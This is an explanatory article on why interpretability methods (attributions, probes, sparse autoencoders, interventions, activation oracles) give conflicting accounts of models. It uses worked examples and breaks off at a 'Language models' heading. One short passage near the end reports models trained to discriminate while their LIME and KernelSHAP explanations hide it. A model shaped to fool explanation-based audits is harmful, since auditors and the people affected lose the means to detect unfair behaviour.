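# What disagreement between interpretability methods reveals about a model

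## The methods compared, and what counts as a conflict between them

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what trained neural networks have learned and how they arrive at their outputs. Training sets the billions of numbers that govern what a network does, and nobody can read the reasons for an output directly from those numbers, so researchers rely on indirect methods. Some methods score the words of an input by importance. Others extract information from the network's internal state, or alter that state and record how the output changes.

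These tools often give conflicting accounts of the same model. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), notes that different methods for scoring inputs can produce substantially different explanations of one prediction. Similar conflicts have arisen over where a network stores a fact and which algorithm it uses to add numbers. A conflict may be a clue that the model does something more complicated than either account allows, or it may come entirely from the tools.

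### Networks, layers and activations

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the function's outputs on examples come closer to the desired ones. A language model is a network that takes text, split into words or word fragments called tokens, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Such a model can be used to classify statements as true or false by giving it a text such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:" and comparing the probabilities it assigns to "TRUE" and "FALSE". Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, did this with LLaMA-2-13B, a model from Meta with 13 billion weights. This task is a convenient example for comparing methods.

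The computation runs through a series of steps called layers, 40 of them in LLaMA-2-13B. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds something to a running total that the model keeps for every token position. One part of the layer, attention, moves information between positions. Another part, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, transforms the information at a single position. Leaving out some rescaling, the total after layer ℓ is

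h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention update + MLP update.

Barez and colleagues describe this running total, which researchers call the residual stream, as a shared channel that all the parts read from and write to. Because the updates are added together, a researcher can ask what any one of them contributed.

An activation is the vector of numbers the network computes at one layer for one input position. In LLaMA-2-13B it has 5,120 entries. A single entry seldom has a clear meaning because it often responds to several unrelated concepts, so researchers look for meaningful directions, which are fixed combinations of all the entries. Marks and Tegmark found that activations for simple true sentences separate from those for false ones when plotted along the two directions in which the activations vary most. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025)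 offer one reason why such a separation might exist. If true statements tend to appear in text next to other true statements, a model that represents whether a statement is true can better predict the words that follow. Their one-layer toy network first memorised individual facts and only much later in training developed a direction separating true from false.

### Five families of method

A feature attribution scores each part of the input for its contribution to one output. The researcher supplies the model, one sentence and one number to explain. For the truth judgement, a natural choice for that number is the margin M = logit(True) − logit(False), where a logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities. Each token in the sentence then gets a score, and one would expect "Chicago" and "Canada" to score highly.

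What the score measures depends on the formula. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) sets out the main ones. The gradient is the rate at which the margin changes when the token's numerical representation shifts slightly. Occlusion is the difference M(x) − M(x without the token). Integrated gradients average the gradient along a straight path from a neutral baseline input to the real one, then multiply by the difference between the two inputs. These are different quantities, although people call all of them "importance". For example, if a function equals x up to x = 1 and stays flat afterwards, its gradient at x = 2 is zero, even though setting x to 0 lowers the output by 1.

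A probe measures decodability, which is how well a given type of classifier can predict a property from a model's internal activations. For example, a researcher collects activations for several hundred sentences labelled true or false, and trains a small classifier to predict the label from the activation. The classifier produces a prediction for each new activation, an accuracy on held-out sentences and, if it is linear, a direction. Ferrando and colleagues stress that high accuracy is evidence that activations and labels are correlated, but not that the model uses the information. The direction depends on how the probe is trained. Logistic regression, the usual choice, looks for the best boundary between the two groups, while the "mass-mean" probe of Marks and Tegmark takes the average activation of the true sentences minus the average activation of the false ones.

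A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It takes a very large collection of activations and learns a dictionary of directions d₁, d₂, … such that a few of them suffice to rebuild any one activation:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …,

with nearly all the strengths f equal to zero. The dictionary is much larger than the activation. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026), for instance, uses one with 32,768 entries for GPT-2 Small, whose activations have 768. For the sentence about Chicago the output would be a short list of active dictionary features, which a person or another language model then labels by looking at the texts that activate them. The target quantity is accurate rebuilding with few active entries. Whether the dictionary contains a "truth" feature therefore depends on whether having one helps with the rebuilding. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026),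 in *Position*, point out that success here yields a sparse description without showing that it is the only one, and that a good label predicts when a feature is active without confirming what the feature does in the computation.

An intervention replaces part of a model's internal state at a chosen location while the model processes an input, and measures how the output changes. In the Chicago experiment, Marks and Tegmark ran the model on the same text with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the sentence true, and stored the activations. They then reran the Chicago version, swapping in one stored activation each time, and recorded how far the balance between "TRUE" and "FALSE" shifted. Three groups of activations affected this balance. The first was over the city name, and the second, late in the network, already encoded the answer. The third was over the end of the sentence and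 its full stop, and Marks and Tegmark suggest that it stores whether the statement is true.

An intervention measures the effect of a particular replacement, at a particular place in the model, on particular inputs. The result depends a good deal on the replacement, which can be zeros, an average over many inputs, random noise or the activation from another input. Ferrando and colleagues warn that zeros and noise may push the model into states it never enters on ordinary text. Interventions are also the usual evidence for a circuit, which is a subset of the network's parts said to carry out a behaviour. The researcher ablates everything outside the subset and checks that the behaviour survives.

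Learned explainers are the newest family. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models, called oracles, to answer questions in words about another model's activations. Their training set had about a million examples, some of which paired the activations of a factual statement with the question "Is this statement true?". The target quantity is the answer the oracle gives when it receives an activation, which is not quite the same as what the examined model has computed. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes how an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that text. For example, an oracle that recovered the words "Chicago" and "Canada" could use its own knowledge of geography to judge the sentence false, even if the examined model had not worked that out.

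Natural language autoencoders describe an activation without being asked a question about it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one language model to turn an activation h into a text z and another to turn z back into an activation, minimising the squared distance between the original and rebuilt activations. That objective doesn't require the text to be readable or true. In practice, a suitable starting point for training keeps the text readable, and much of it is informative, but it can contain false details. For example, if the activation comes from a passage about a dynasty, the text may name a king whom the passage never mentions.

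### Real and apparent conflicts

Two accounts of a model conflict when they concern the same model, behaviour, inputs and level of detail, and cannot both be right. Each condition excludes some familiar disputes. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) separates disagreement between methods applied to one trained model from disagreement between explanations of different models that make the same predictions. The second kind may only mean that the models solve the task differently. A circuit found on affirmative sentences need not match one found on sentences containing "not". A description of attention heads can be compatible with a description of the algorithm those heads implement.

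Two methods that measure different quantities can seem to conflict when they don't. In the most common example, one researcher reports that a probe can recover whether a statement is true from the activations at some layer, and another reports that ablating that information there changes nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses a tiny system to show how both can be right. The input X is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A probe on A recovers X perfectly, yet setting A to zero leaves the output correct on every input because B carries the same value. The results are compatible because the probe measured what A contains, while the ablation measured what the system loses without A.

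Something similar happens in real models, though less neatly. Marks and Tegmark took several truth directions and scaled each so that, according to its own probe, adding it would turn the average false statement into the average true one. They then added each direction to the activations at the end of false sentences. They scored the effect from 0, if the model's answers didn't change, to 1, if it labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as true ones. Two of the directions came from sentences about cities, and the test sentences were about Spanish vocabulary. In LLaMA-2-13B, the logistic-regression direction scored 0.13 and the mass-mean direction 0.77, although the probes classified the test sentences about equally well. The two results agree as statements about classification. They conflict only if someone calls each direction "the truth direction of the model", in which case the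 intervention favours the mass-mean direction.

An intervention measures the effect of adding a vector, but showing that the vector represents truth takes separate evidence. A mass-mean direction taken from text with likely or unlikely endings, where truth plays no part, scored 0.70 in the same test. Marks and Tegmark suspect this happened because truth and probability correlate strongly (r = 0.95) in the Spanish sentences.

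Joshi and colleagues arrange causal questions on a ladder. The bottom rung covers associations between activations and outputs, the middle rung covers the effects of interventions, and the top rung covers what would have happened on a particular input if some internal state had been different. Evidence from one rung does not support claims on a higher one. They give the example of refusal, when a model declines to answer a harmful request. A good probe shows that refusal can be decoded from a layer, and a successful intervention shows that changing the layer changes refusal under the tested conditions, but neither shows that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism.

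For feature attributions, a short procedure can tell the two kinds of conflict apart. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends first checking that both methods explain the same output number and divide the input into the same pieces, then comparing their baselines and their rules for missing inputs, and finally measuring how much of the gap is approximation error. Only a difference that remains after these checks counts as substantive. The early checks rule out the most commonly reported disagreements, because the methods compute different quantities and had no reason to agree. The same order of checks seems sensible for the other families too, though harder to carry out when one method produces a direction and the other a paragraph of English.

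### Four sources of disagreement

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found "responses" to photographs in a dead fish. The paper treats an explanation e as a simplified stand-in for the model and scores it by how well it answers a chosen set of questions about the model:

L(e) = average over questions q of D(the model's answer to q, the answer e implies).

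Here D measures the difference between two answers. A method thus involves three choices: which questions to ask, which explanations to admit (such as linear directions or circuits), and how to measure error. Any of four problems can make two methods disagree.

Estimation error is the variation that comes from limited data, random seeds, arbitrary settings, and testing many hypotheses without correction. For example, two truth probes trained on different halves of the same set of sentences will have somewhat different directions. More data or more runs will reduce this variation without any change to the model, so it is a property of the method.

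Sometimes even the best admissible explanation fits poorly, which statisticians call misspecification. The lowest achievable L then stays high however much data one collects. The truth example may be such a case. At one intermediate layer of LLaMA-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark found that true and false statements about cities separated along one direction, and their negations along a roughly perpendicular one. A single truth direction will therefore fit that layer poorly, and two methods may find different directions. Although the researcher chose the form of explanation, its poor fit is still evidence about the model.

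A method may also measure something other than what its user claims. A probe trained only on affirmative city sentences might pick up how closely a city and a country are associated, since "Paris" and "France" go together whether or not the sentence contains "not". If its user reports that the probe measures truth, the mismatch is between the method and the wording of the report, and correcting it requires no discovery about the network.

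That leaves non-uniqueness, where several incompatible explanations pass the same test equally well. In the two-unit system, we can test a candidate circuit by setting everything outside it to zero and comparing the output with the full system's. The circuit containing only A, the circuit containing only B and the circuit containing both all have error 0, while the empty circuit has error p, where p is the probability that X = 1. Two careful researchers could therefore report different circuits, one A and the other B, both with perfect scores. Preferring smaller circuits does not help, because A alone and B alone are the same size and the system is symmetric between them.

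The test can also check what the system outputs when someone forces A to 1. The real system always outputs 1. The circuit containing only B doesn't include A, so it still predicts X, which is wrong whenever X = 0. Forcing B to 1 rules out the circuit containing only A in the same way, leaving only the circuit that contains both.

Non-uniqueness can therefore come from the model or from the method. The two-unit system has two sufficient pathways, a condition known as overdetermination, and this produces the rival circuits, though a more demanding test could tell them apart. In other cases the non-uniqueness comes only from the method. Many different probes can fit the same labelled sentences even if the network handles truth in a single way, because the class of admissible probes is wide and the data are few. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this underspecification and notes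 that restricting the admissible explanations helps against it, while overdetermination requires more searching interventions. Researchers who enumerated every explanation of very small logic networks found many such ties, and in a large network nobody knows in advance which interventions would break them.

### Complexity in the model or artifacts of the methods

A disagreement that remains after these checks has two opposing interpretations. *XALIGN* (2026), which presents a visual tool for comparing explanations, relays the view that disagreement is an important source of insight into a model's behaviour. On that view, methods should diverge most where the model is most complex. The sceptical view is that divergence mostly reflects choices of baseline, dictionary size or seed, and would look much the same for a simple model. Testing these views against actual conflicts requires deciding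 what "complexity" means, and the word covers at least three separate properties.

Disagreement can mean that the model has interactions, where the effect of one part of the input depends on another. For example, "not" reverses what "Canada" contributes to the truth of a sentence about Chicago, and no single score for "Canada" can express that. The evidence that interactions matter for attributions is fairly direct. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* compares three attribution methods on two classifiers trained on dictionary features. The methods are algebraically equivalent on the linear classifier, which has no interactions, and can differ only on the nonlinear one. *GRANITE* (2026) traces attribution disagreement to interactions and to correlations among the input features, and finds that explanations are consistent when both are absent. Those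 correlations are a property of the data, so some of the disagreement comes from outside the model.

Complexity can also mean redundancy, as in the two-unit system. Ferrando and colleagues describe a more troublesome version in large networks, called self-repair, in which later components change their behaviour after an ablation and partly make up for what was lost. Redundancy should be recognisable because a probe succeeds at several places, ablating any one of them has little effect, and ablating them together has a large effect.

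The third sense of complexity concerns how the model represents a concept. A concept may be spread over many units and layers, or may need several dimensions where a method allows only one. Barez and colleagues caution that finding one direction that controls refusal does not show that this direction is the model's whole representation of refusal. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) starts from earlier work on truth by Bürger and colleagues, which describes a subspace sensitive to whether a sentence is affirmative or negated. Complexity in this sense need not grow with the size of the model. In LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" separate in the opposite direction to statements of the form "x is smaller than y". The geometry is simpler in the 70-billion-weight version, where Marks and Tegmark found that both kinds of statement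 separate along a common direction.

If disagreement reflects the model's complexity, it should persist when the methods estimate the same quantity, recur across random seeds, and be larger in models with more interactions, redundancy or dimensions. If it is mostly an artifact, it should shrink with more data and change with the methods' settings even when the model stays fixed. Testing this requires evidence of complexity that is independent of the disagreement, such as a joint ablation or a network small enough to analyse completely.

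## Feature attributions of a single prediction

Feature attributions are a convenient place to start because each score comes from an explicit formula. For a small enough function, one can calculate every method's scores by hand and find out why they disagree. These disagreements also arise in practice, because data scientists usually apply more than one attribution method when they explain decisions such as loan refusals.

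### How the methods compute their scores

Let f(x) be the output number to explain, x₁, x₂, … the features of the input, and b the baseline, such as a row of zeros or a black image. The gradient, occlusion and integrated gradients, already introduced, and a fourth method, gradient times input, have short formulas:

- Gradient: ∂f/∂xᵢ at the input. A variant called SmoothGrad averages this slope over many copies of the input with random noise added.
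- Gradient times input: xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ, so a feature whose value is zero always scores zero.
- Occlusion: f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced by bᵢ).
- Integrated gradients: (xᵢ − bᵢ) · (average of ∂f/∂xᵢ on the line from b to x).

LIME makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the scores, which depend on how the user alters the copies and how fast the weights fall with distance.

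Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. In feature attribution, all features start at the baseline and switch to their real values one at a time. The score of feature i is the change in output when it switches, averaged over every possible order. With d features there are 2^d combinations to evaluate, so software usually evaluates only a sample. KernelSHAP, part of the SHAP package, estimates the Shapley values from this sample with a weighted linear regression. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* explains that this is the LIME procedure with weights chosen so that the coefficients equal the Shapley values.

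These formulas estimate different quantities. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) distinguishes local sensitivity, which gradients and LIME estimate, from the contribution relative to a chosen baseline, which SHAP estimates. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, illustrate the difference with simulated data in which the outcome is X₁ + X₂ + X₃² + X₄ plus noise, and X₂ averages 2. A network trained on these data gives X₂ a gradient close to 1 for every case. Gradient times input gives X₂ a score of about 2 on average, and integrated gradients, with the average case as baseline, gives it scores centred on zero. All three are right because the first is a slope, the second a contribution to the output, and the third a contribution relative to that of an average case.

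### The disagreement problem

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named these conflicts in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They first interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all thought the raw scores of different methods were not comparable. They minded when methods differed on which features ranked highest, in what order, or with what sign. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

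The researchers turned these complaints into six measures of agreement. Four of them look at the k highest-scoring features in explanations A and B. Feature agreement is the share of features that appear in both lists:

|top k of A ∩ top k of B| / k.

Rank agreement counts only the shared features that hold the same position in both lists. Sign agreement counts only those with the same sign in both, and signed rank agreement requires the same position and sign. The other two measures apply to any set of features the user chooses. Rank correlation is Spearman's coefficient, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

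Krishna and colleagues applied six methods (LIME, KernelSHAP, gradients, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad) to models for four datasets: the COMPAS risk scores of 4,937 criminal defendants, the credit records of 1,000 German loan applicants, a large set of news sentences, and photographs. The COMPAS data have only seven features, yet 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for some defendants. The methods disagreed more on the news sentences, where rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs.

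On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole regions of the image, had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the size of the scored units, regions or pixels, matters. It probably does, but the two figures come from different pairs of methods, so we can't tell from them how much unit size contributes. LIME and SHAP don't always agree, either. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.14 between them on a neural network that detects attacks in computer traffic.

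In a second study, 25 researchers and engineers compared pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network and said which they would rely on. When they saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP 67% of the time and gradient times input 7%. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recently it had appeared, and another third were that the explanation matched the participant's intuition. Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Two of them proposed measuring which explanation was more faithful, while the other 12 relied on personal rules of thumb or had no way to decide. The paper's headline figure of 86% is these 12 of 14 people, so it is a rough estimate at best.

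On the tabular data, gradients and SmoothGrad consistently agreed with each other, as did gradient times input and integrated gradients, but methods from different pairs consistently disagreed. This pattern may indicate where much of the conflict comes from.

### A linear model and an interaction

Even the linear model f(x) = 2x₁ + 3x₂ reproduces that pattern at the input (3, 1) with baseline (0, 0). The gradient is (2, 3), which ranks x₂ first. Gradient times input is (2 × 3, 3 × 1) = (6, 3), which ranks x₁ first. Occlusion also gives (6, 3), because the output falls from 9 to 3 without x₁ and from 9 to 6 without x₂. Integrated gradients and Shapley values give (6, 3) too. LIME returns (2, 3) if it fits the features' values, and (6, 3) if it fits their presence or absence.

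The attributions (2, 3) and (6, 3) do not conflict, even though their rank correlation is −1, the lowest possible. The output rises faster per unit of x₂, while x₁ contributes more to this output because its value is three times as large. Both statements are true of the model, and studying it further could not favour either.

Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement between attribution methods may grow with the complexity of the model. They found similar or stronger disagreement for neural networks compared with logistic regression. But logistic regression is a weighted sum passed through a fixed curve, so where disagreement was similar for the two, most of it probably came from differences between the methods' formulas.

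If the model is instead f(x) = x₁x₂ + x₁, the effect of each feature depends on the other. At (3, 1) the output is 6. The gradient is (x₂ + 1, x₁) = (2, 3), as before, and gradient times input is again (6, 3). Occlusion also gives (6, 3), because the output falls from 6 to 0 without x₁ and from 6 to 3 without x₂.

The Shapley value averages each input's effect on the output over the two orders in which the inputs can be switched on. If x₁ is switched on first, it raises the output from 0 to 3, and if second, from 0 to 6, so its score is 4.5. For x₂ the changes are 0 and 3, so its score is 1.5. Integrated gradients gives the same scores by averaging slopes along the line from (0, 0) to (3, 1), which consists of the points (3t, t) for t between 0 and 1. The slope in x₁ is t + 1, which averages 1.5, and multiplying by 3 gives 4.5. The slope in x₂ is 3t, which also averages 1.5, and multiplying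 by 1 gives 1.5.

| | 2x₁ + 3x₂ | x₁x₂ + x₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Output at (3, 1) | 9 | 6 |
| Gradient | (2, 3) | (2, 3) |
| Gradient times input | (6, 3) | (6, 3) |
| Occlusion | (6, 3) | (6, 3) |
| Integrated gradients | (6, 3) | (4.5, 1.5) |
| Shapley value | (6, 3) | (4.5, 1.5) |

For the second model, occlusion and the Shapley value explain the same output with the same features and baseline, and still differ by 1.5 on each feature. The term x₁x₂ equals 3 at this input and vanishes if either feature is zero. Occlusion therefore charges all of it to both features, which is why its scores add up to 9 when the output is only 6. The Shapley value gives each feature half. For any function of two features the gap between the two methods is

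½ · [f(x₁, x₂) − f(x₁, b₂) − f(b₁, x₂) + f(b₁, b₂)],

which is zero when the features do not interact. The gap of 1.5 is therefore a fact about the model. Gradients, gradient times input and occlusion each give identical scores for the two models, so none of them could reveal the interaction at this input, whereas comparing occlusion with the Shapley value does.

How to divide an interaction between features is a matter of convention. For f(x) = x₁²x₂, whose output at (3, 1) is 9, the Shapley value splits the output equally as (4.5, 4.5), while integrated gradients give (6, 3) because x₁ enters with a higher power. Both pairs add up to 9, and no experiment on the model can show which division is correct.

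Methods can also disagree about a model with no interactions. If the baseline for the linear model is (3, 0) instead of (0, 0), x₁ scores zero because it no longer differs from the baseline. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which studies flood detection in radar images, notes that an important image region can likewise score low because its values happen to match the baseline.

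Shapley values also depend on how the software fills in missing features. It can use baseline values or infer likely values from the remaining features. Suppose f(x) = x₁, and in the data x₂ always equals x₁ and both average zero. At (3, 3), using baseline values gives scores of (3, 0). Using inferred values gives (1.5, 1.5), because x₁ can be inferred from x₂ alone, even though the model ignores x₂. *GRANITE* traces some disagreement to such correlations and finds this disagreement even for a feature that enters its example model linearly.

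### Approximations over different neighbourhoods

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022), by Tessa Han and colleagues, shows more generally that eight popular methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion and the gradient methods, all approximate the model with a simpler function around the input. The methods differ in the neighbourhood over which they fit the simpler function and in the loss function they use to measure its error.

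The interaction example shows why the neighbourhood matters. Very close to (3, 1), the plane that best fits x₁x₂ + x₁ has slopes (2, 3), which is the gradient. If the neighbourhood is instead the four points that occlusion and Shapley values use, (0, 0), (3, 0), (0, 1) and (3, 1), the best-fitting plane has slopes (1.5, 1.5). Multiplying these slopes by the feature values gives the Shapley scores (4.5, 1.5). This plane misses each of the four points by 0.75, which is a case of misspecification.

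The paper also proves that no method can be the best approximation over every neighbourhood, a "no free lunch" theorem. It sensibly recommends choosing a method by how faithful it is to the model, but this leaves users to decide which neighbourhood they care about. A loan applicant who could raise her income by 5% needs a much smaller neighbourhood than an auditor who wants to compare her with a typical successful applicant. If the model were linear, the slopes would be the same in both neighbourhoods, so a difference between them shows that the model is curved or contains interactions.

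### What the impossibility theorem rules out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a well-known theorem about what a user can infer from a single method's scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* incorrectly describes the theorem as proof that no method can satisfy a short list of reasonable properties, which makes disagreement between methods sound inevitable.

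It applies to methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the output minus the average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions that each use one feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

The user wants to know how the output behaves when feature j moves by up to δ from its current value and the other features stay fixed. For instance, does the output rise or fall? The user looks only at the attribution and applies any decision rule whatsoever. Specificity is the probability of correctly keeping the first hypothesis ("it rises") when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of correctly rejecting it when the second ("it falls") is true. Both refer to the worst case over all models that fit the hypothesis. For every complete and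 linear method, the theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Someone who ignored the model and tossed a coin would achieve equality, so the attribution gives no guaranteed improvement over guessing.

The result requires two assumptions. The first is that the baseline puts some weight outside the small interval around the current value, which it nearly always does. The second is that the class of possible models includes functions that behave as specified inside the interval and are piecewise linear outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this second condition, but linear models do not.

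The fact behind the proof is easiest to see with one feature. If the baseline is 0 and the input is 1, completeness fixes the score at f(1) − f(0), whatever the function does in between. The function f(z) = z gives a score of 1 and is rising at the input. A second function rises from 0 at z = 0 to 1.5 at z = 0.5, then falls with slope −1, passing through 1 at z = 1. It also gives a score of 1, but it is falling at the input. Bilodeau and colleagues show that such a function exists for any combination of score and local behaviour.

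The theorem concerns the worst case, and the methods might do better on real networks. The researchers trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested whether the methods could tell if increasing a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to that feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but on images every method was comparable to guessing.

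The theorem does not apply to gradients, because they do not depend on a baseline. For small enough changes to the input, gradients perfectly identify whether the output is sensitive to a feature. This contrast confirms that integrated gradients fail because they measure a different quantity. They correctly divide up the output's difference from the baseline, but that division does not show how the output responds to small changes at the input. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that even gradients are uninformative if the user knows only that the function is differentiable, because its slope at one point does not constrain its behavior elsewhere. Explanations become informative if the user can also assume that the model is simple or robust.

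A user with a definite question can also skip attribution, change the feature and run the model to see what happens. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to tell whether a model reacts to a group of ten features, such as the pixels of a watermark, assuming that the output cannot change faster than its inputs. The procedure never reports a reaction that isn't there, and it detects a real one over 90% of the time. Testing the model directly is probably the most direct way to settle many disputes between attributions.

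### Checking whether two attributions are comparable

The protocol in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* compares outputs, features, baselines and approximation error before a disagreement counts as substantive. It handles the examples above fairly well. It would set aside the conflict between pixels and regions at the first step, and the conflict between the gradient and occlusion because only occlusion has a baseline. Occlusion and the Shapley value pass every check on x₁x₂ + x₁, so their difference of 1.5 would correctly count as substantive.

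The survey also states a principle stricter than its protocol. Under this principle, a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that they share the same rule for missing features, baseline, path and perturbations. Any other disagreement "reflects the choices, not the model."

This principle goes too far. It would dismiss the gap between occlusion and the Shapley value because their perturbations differ. Occlusion removes a feature only from the complete input, while the Shapley value also removes it from partial ones. But with both methods held fixed, the gap is 0 for the linear model and 1.5 for the model with an interaction, so it depends on the model. And if two methods shared every choice, they would compute the same quantity and could differ only through approximation error. *GRANITE* uses nearly the opposite convention, reserving the word "disagreement"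 for differences that come from the rule for missing features or the treatment of interactions. That seems more useful, provided the user knows what each method computes and can work out what the difference between them means.

Making two methods more comparable also makes their agreement weaker evidence that their explanations are correct. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* reports correlations above 0.91 between integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which traces differences from a reference input backwards through the layers. Both methods explained the same neural network and used the same rule to choose the reference, so the paper treats the high correlations as a sign that the set-up is coherent, not as an independent check on the explanations.

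### Training models so that explanations agree

One can also change the model, rather than the methods, to reduce disagreement. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues, 2023) trains networks with an objective that rewards both accuracy and correlation between the gradient and integrated gradients. A weight λ between 0 and 1 sets the balance, and λ = 0 is ordinary training.

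Agreement improved on new data. For a network trained on Californian housing data with λ = 0.5, pairwise rank agreement between the two methods rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, which were not part of the objective, rose from 56% to 79%. On an electricity dataset, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, and the networks still outperformed linear models.

Consensus training might have taught the networks to produce explanations that agree but say little about how the networks work. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested this by adding random features that carry no information. In the electricity data, LIME placed at least one of them among the top five features 11.8% of the time after ordinary training and 9.1% of the time after consensus training. Explanations unrelated to the network would have done so over 98% of the time. This is decent evidence that the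 explanations are not entirely uninformative, but it tests only whether useless features score low. The scores of the useful features could still be misleading.

Alternatively, the training may make the model simpler. The easiest way to make the gradient at the input equal the average gradient along the path from the baseline is to keep the gradient constant along the path, as in a linear model. To measure this, the researchers took flat slices through the input space and fitted a linear function to the network's output on each. The fitting error fell as λ rose, so the networks did become more linear.

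However, a control experiment used weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small. This reduced the error of the linear fit by a similar amount but barely improved agreement. Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that linearity alone is not enough to produce agreement. Their result may partly reflect how they measured linearity. They used the absolute error, which shrinks whenever the outputs shrink, and weight decay may shrink the outputs without making the function more linear. They also measured it on slices through data points, whereas integrated gradients depend on the path from the baseline.

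Consensus training seems to simplify the model more than it hides the problem, at least along the paths that the objective covers. But the explanations that agree describe a new model, so the procedure doesn't help someone auditing an existing one. It also gives whoever trains the model control over the explanations, which can be misused. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes work by Slack and colleagues, who trained models that discriminated on real data but whose LIME and KernelSHAP explanations didn't reveal it. This worked because both tools query the model on unrealistic inputs, where it can behave differently.

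### Why a faithfulness score cannot pick the winner

It would be convenient to settle these conflicts by measuring which explanation is more faithful. Researchers have proposed many such measures, but the measures conflict too. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove this for three widely used ones:

- Infidelity treats the scores as predictions. It perturbs the input, uses the scores to predict the change in output, and averages the squared error. Lower is better.
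- Sufficiency keeps only the top-ranked features and measures how far the output falls. Lower is better.
- Comprehensiveness removes the top-ranked features and measures how far the output falls. Higher is better.

Their proof is a small example with four features, each of which is either on or off. With all four on, the output is 20. Turning off one feature lowers it by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. Infidelity in this example perturbs one feature at a time, and the other two criteria use the top two features. Three explanations compete:

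| Scores | Top two features | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation scores best on one criterion, shown in bold, and any two criteria rank some pair of explanations in opposite orders. The first explanation perfectly predicts the effect of changing any single feature. But its top two features have little effect on their own, since the output with only features 1 and 2 on is 20 − 19 = 1. The function is fairly ordinary, since turning a feature on never lowers the output.

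The conflict over which explanation is best depends on interactions between features. If the output were a sum of separate positive contributions, the explanation that listed those contributions would have an infidelity of zero, and its top two features would be the pair that retains the most output when kept and reduces the output most when removed. All three criteria would therefore give it the best score, although they could still rank two flawed explanations differently. In the example, feature 1 has a large effect when the others are on but almost none when only feature 2 is on with it, so no single list can do well on all three criteria.

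Shanklin and colleagues argue that such conflicts are not measurement errors. An explanation is faithful if it describes the model accurately, but a list of scores has no single definite meaning. It may mean that the output depends on the top features, that those features suffice for the output, or that the scores predict the effects of changes. Someone has to choose which meaning is intended, and the choice depends on what the explanation is for.

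Shanklin and colleagues' main example is the notice that American lenders must send when they refuse credit, which has to state the principal reasons. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons by Shapley values, measured against an approved reference applicant. Shanklin and colleagues show that using this method means adopting a particular criterion of faithfulness, and that the law and the purpose of the notices justify some parts of that criterion but leave others open.

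Some tests can rule out an attribution method regardless of what the explanation is for. For example, some image attribution methods produce much the same picture after researchers randomise the network's weights, so those pictures are not good explanations of the network for any purpose. However, several incompatible methods usually pass such tests.

### Language models

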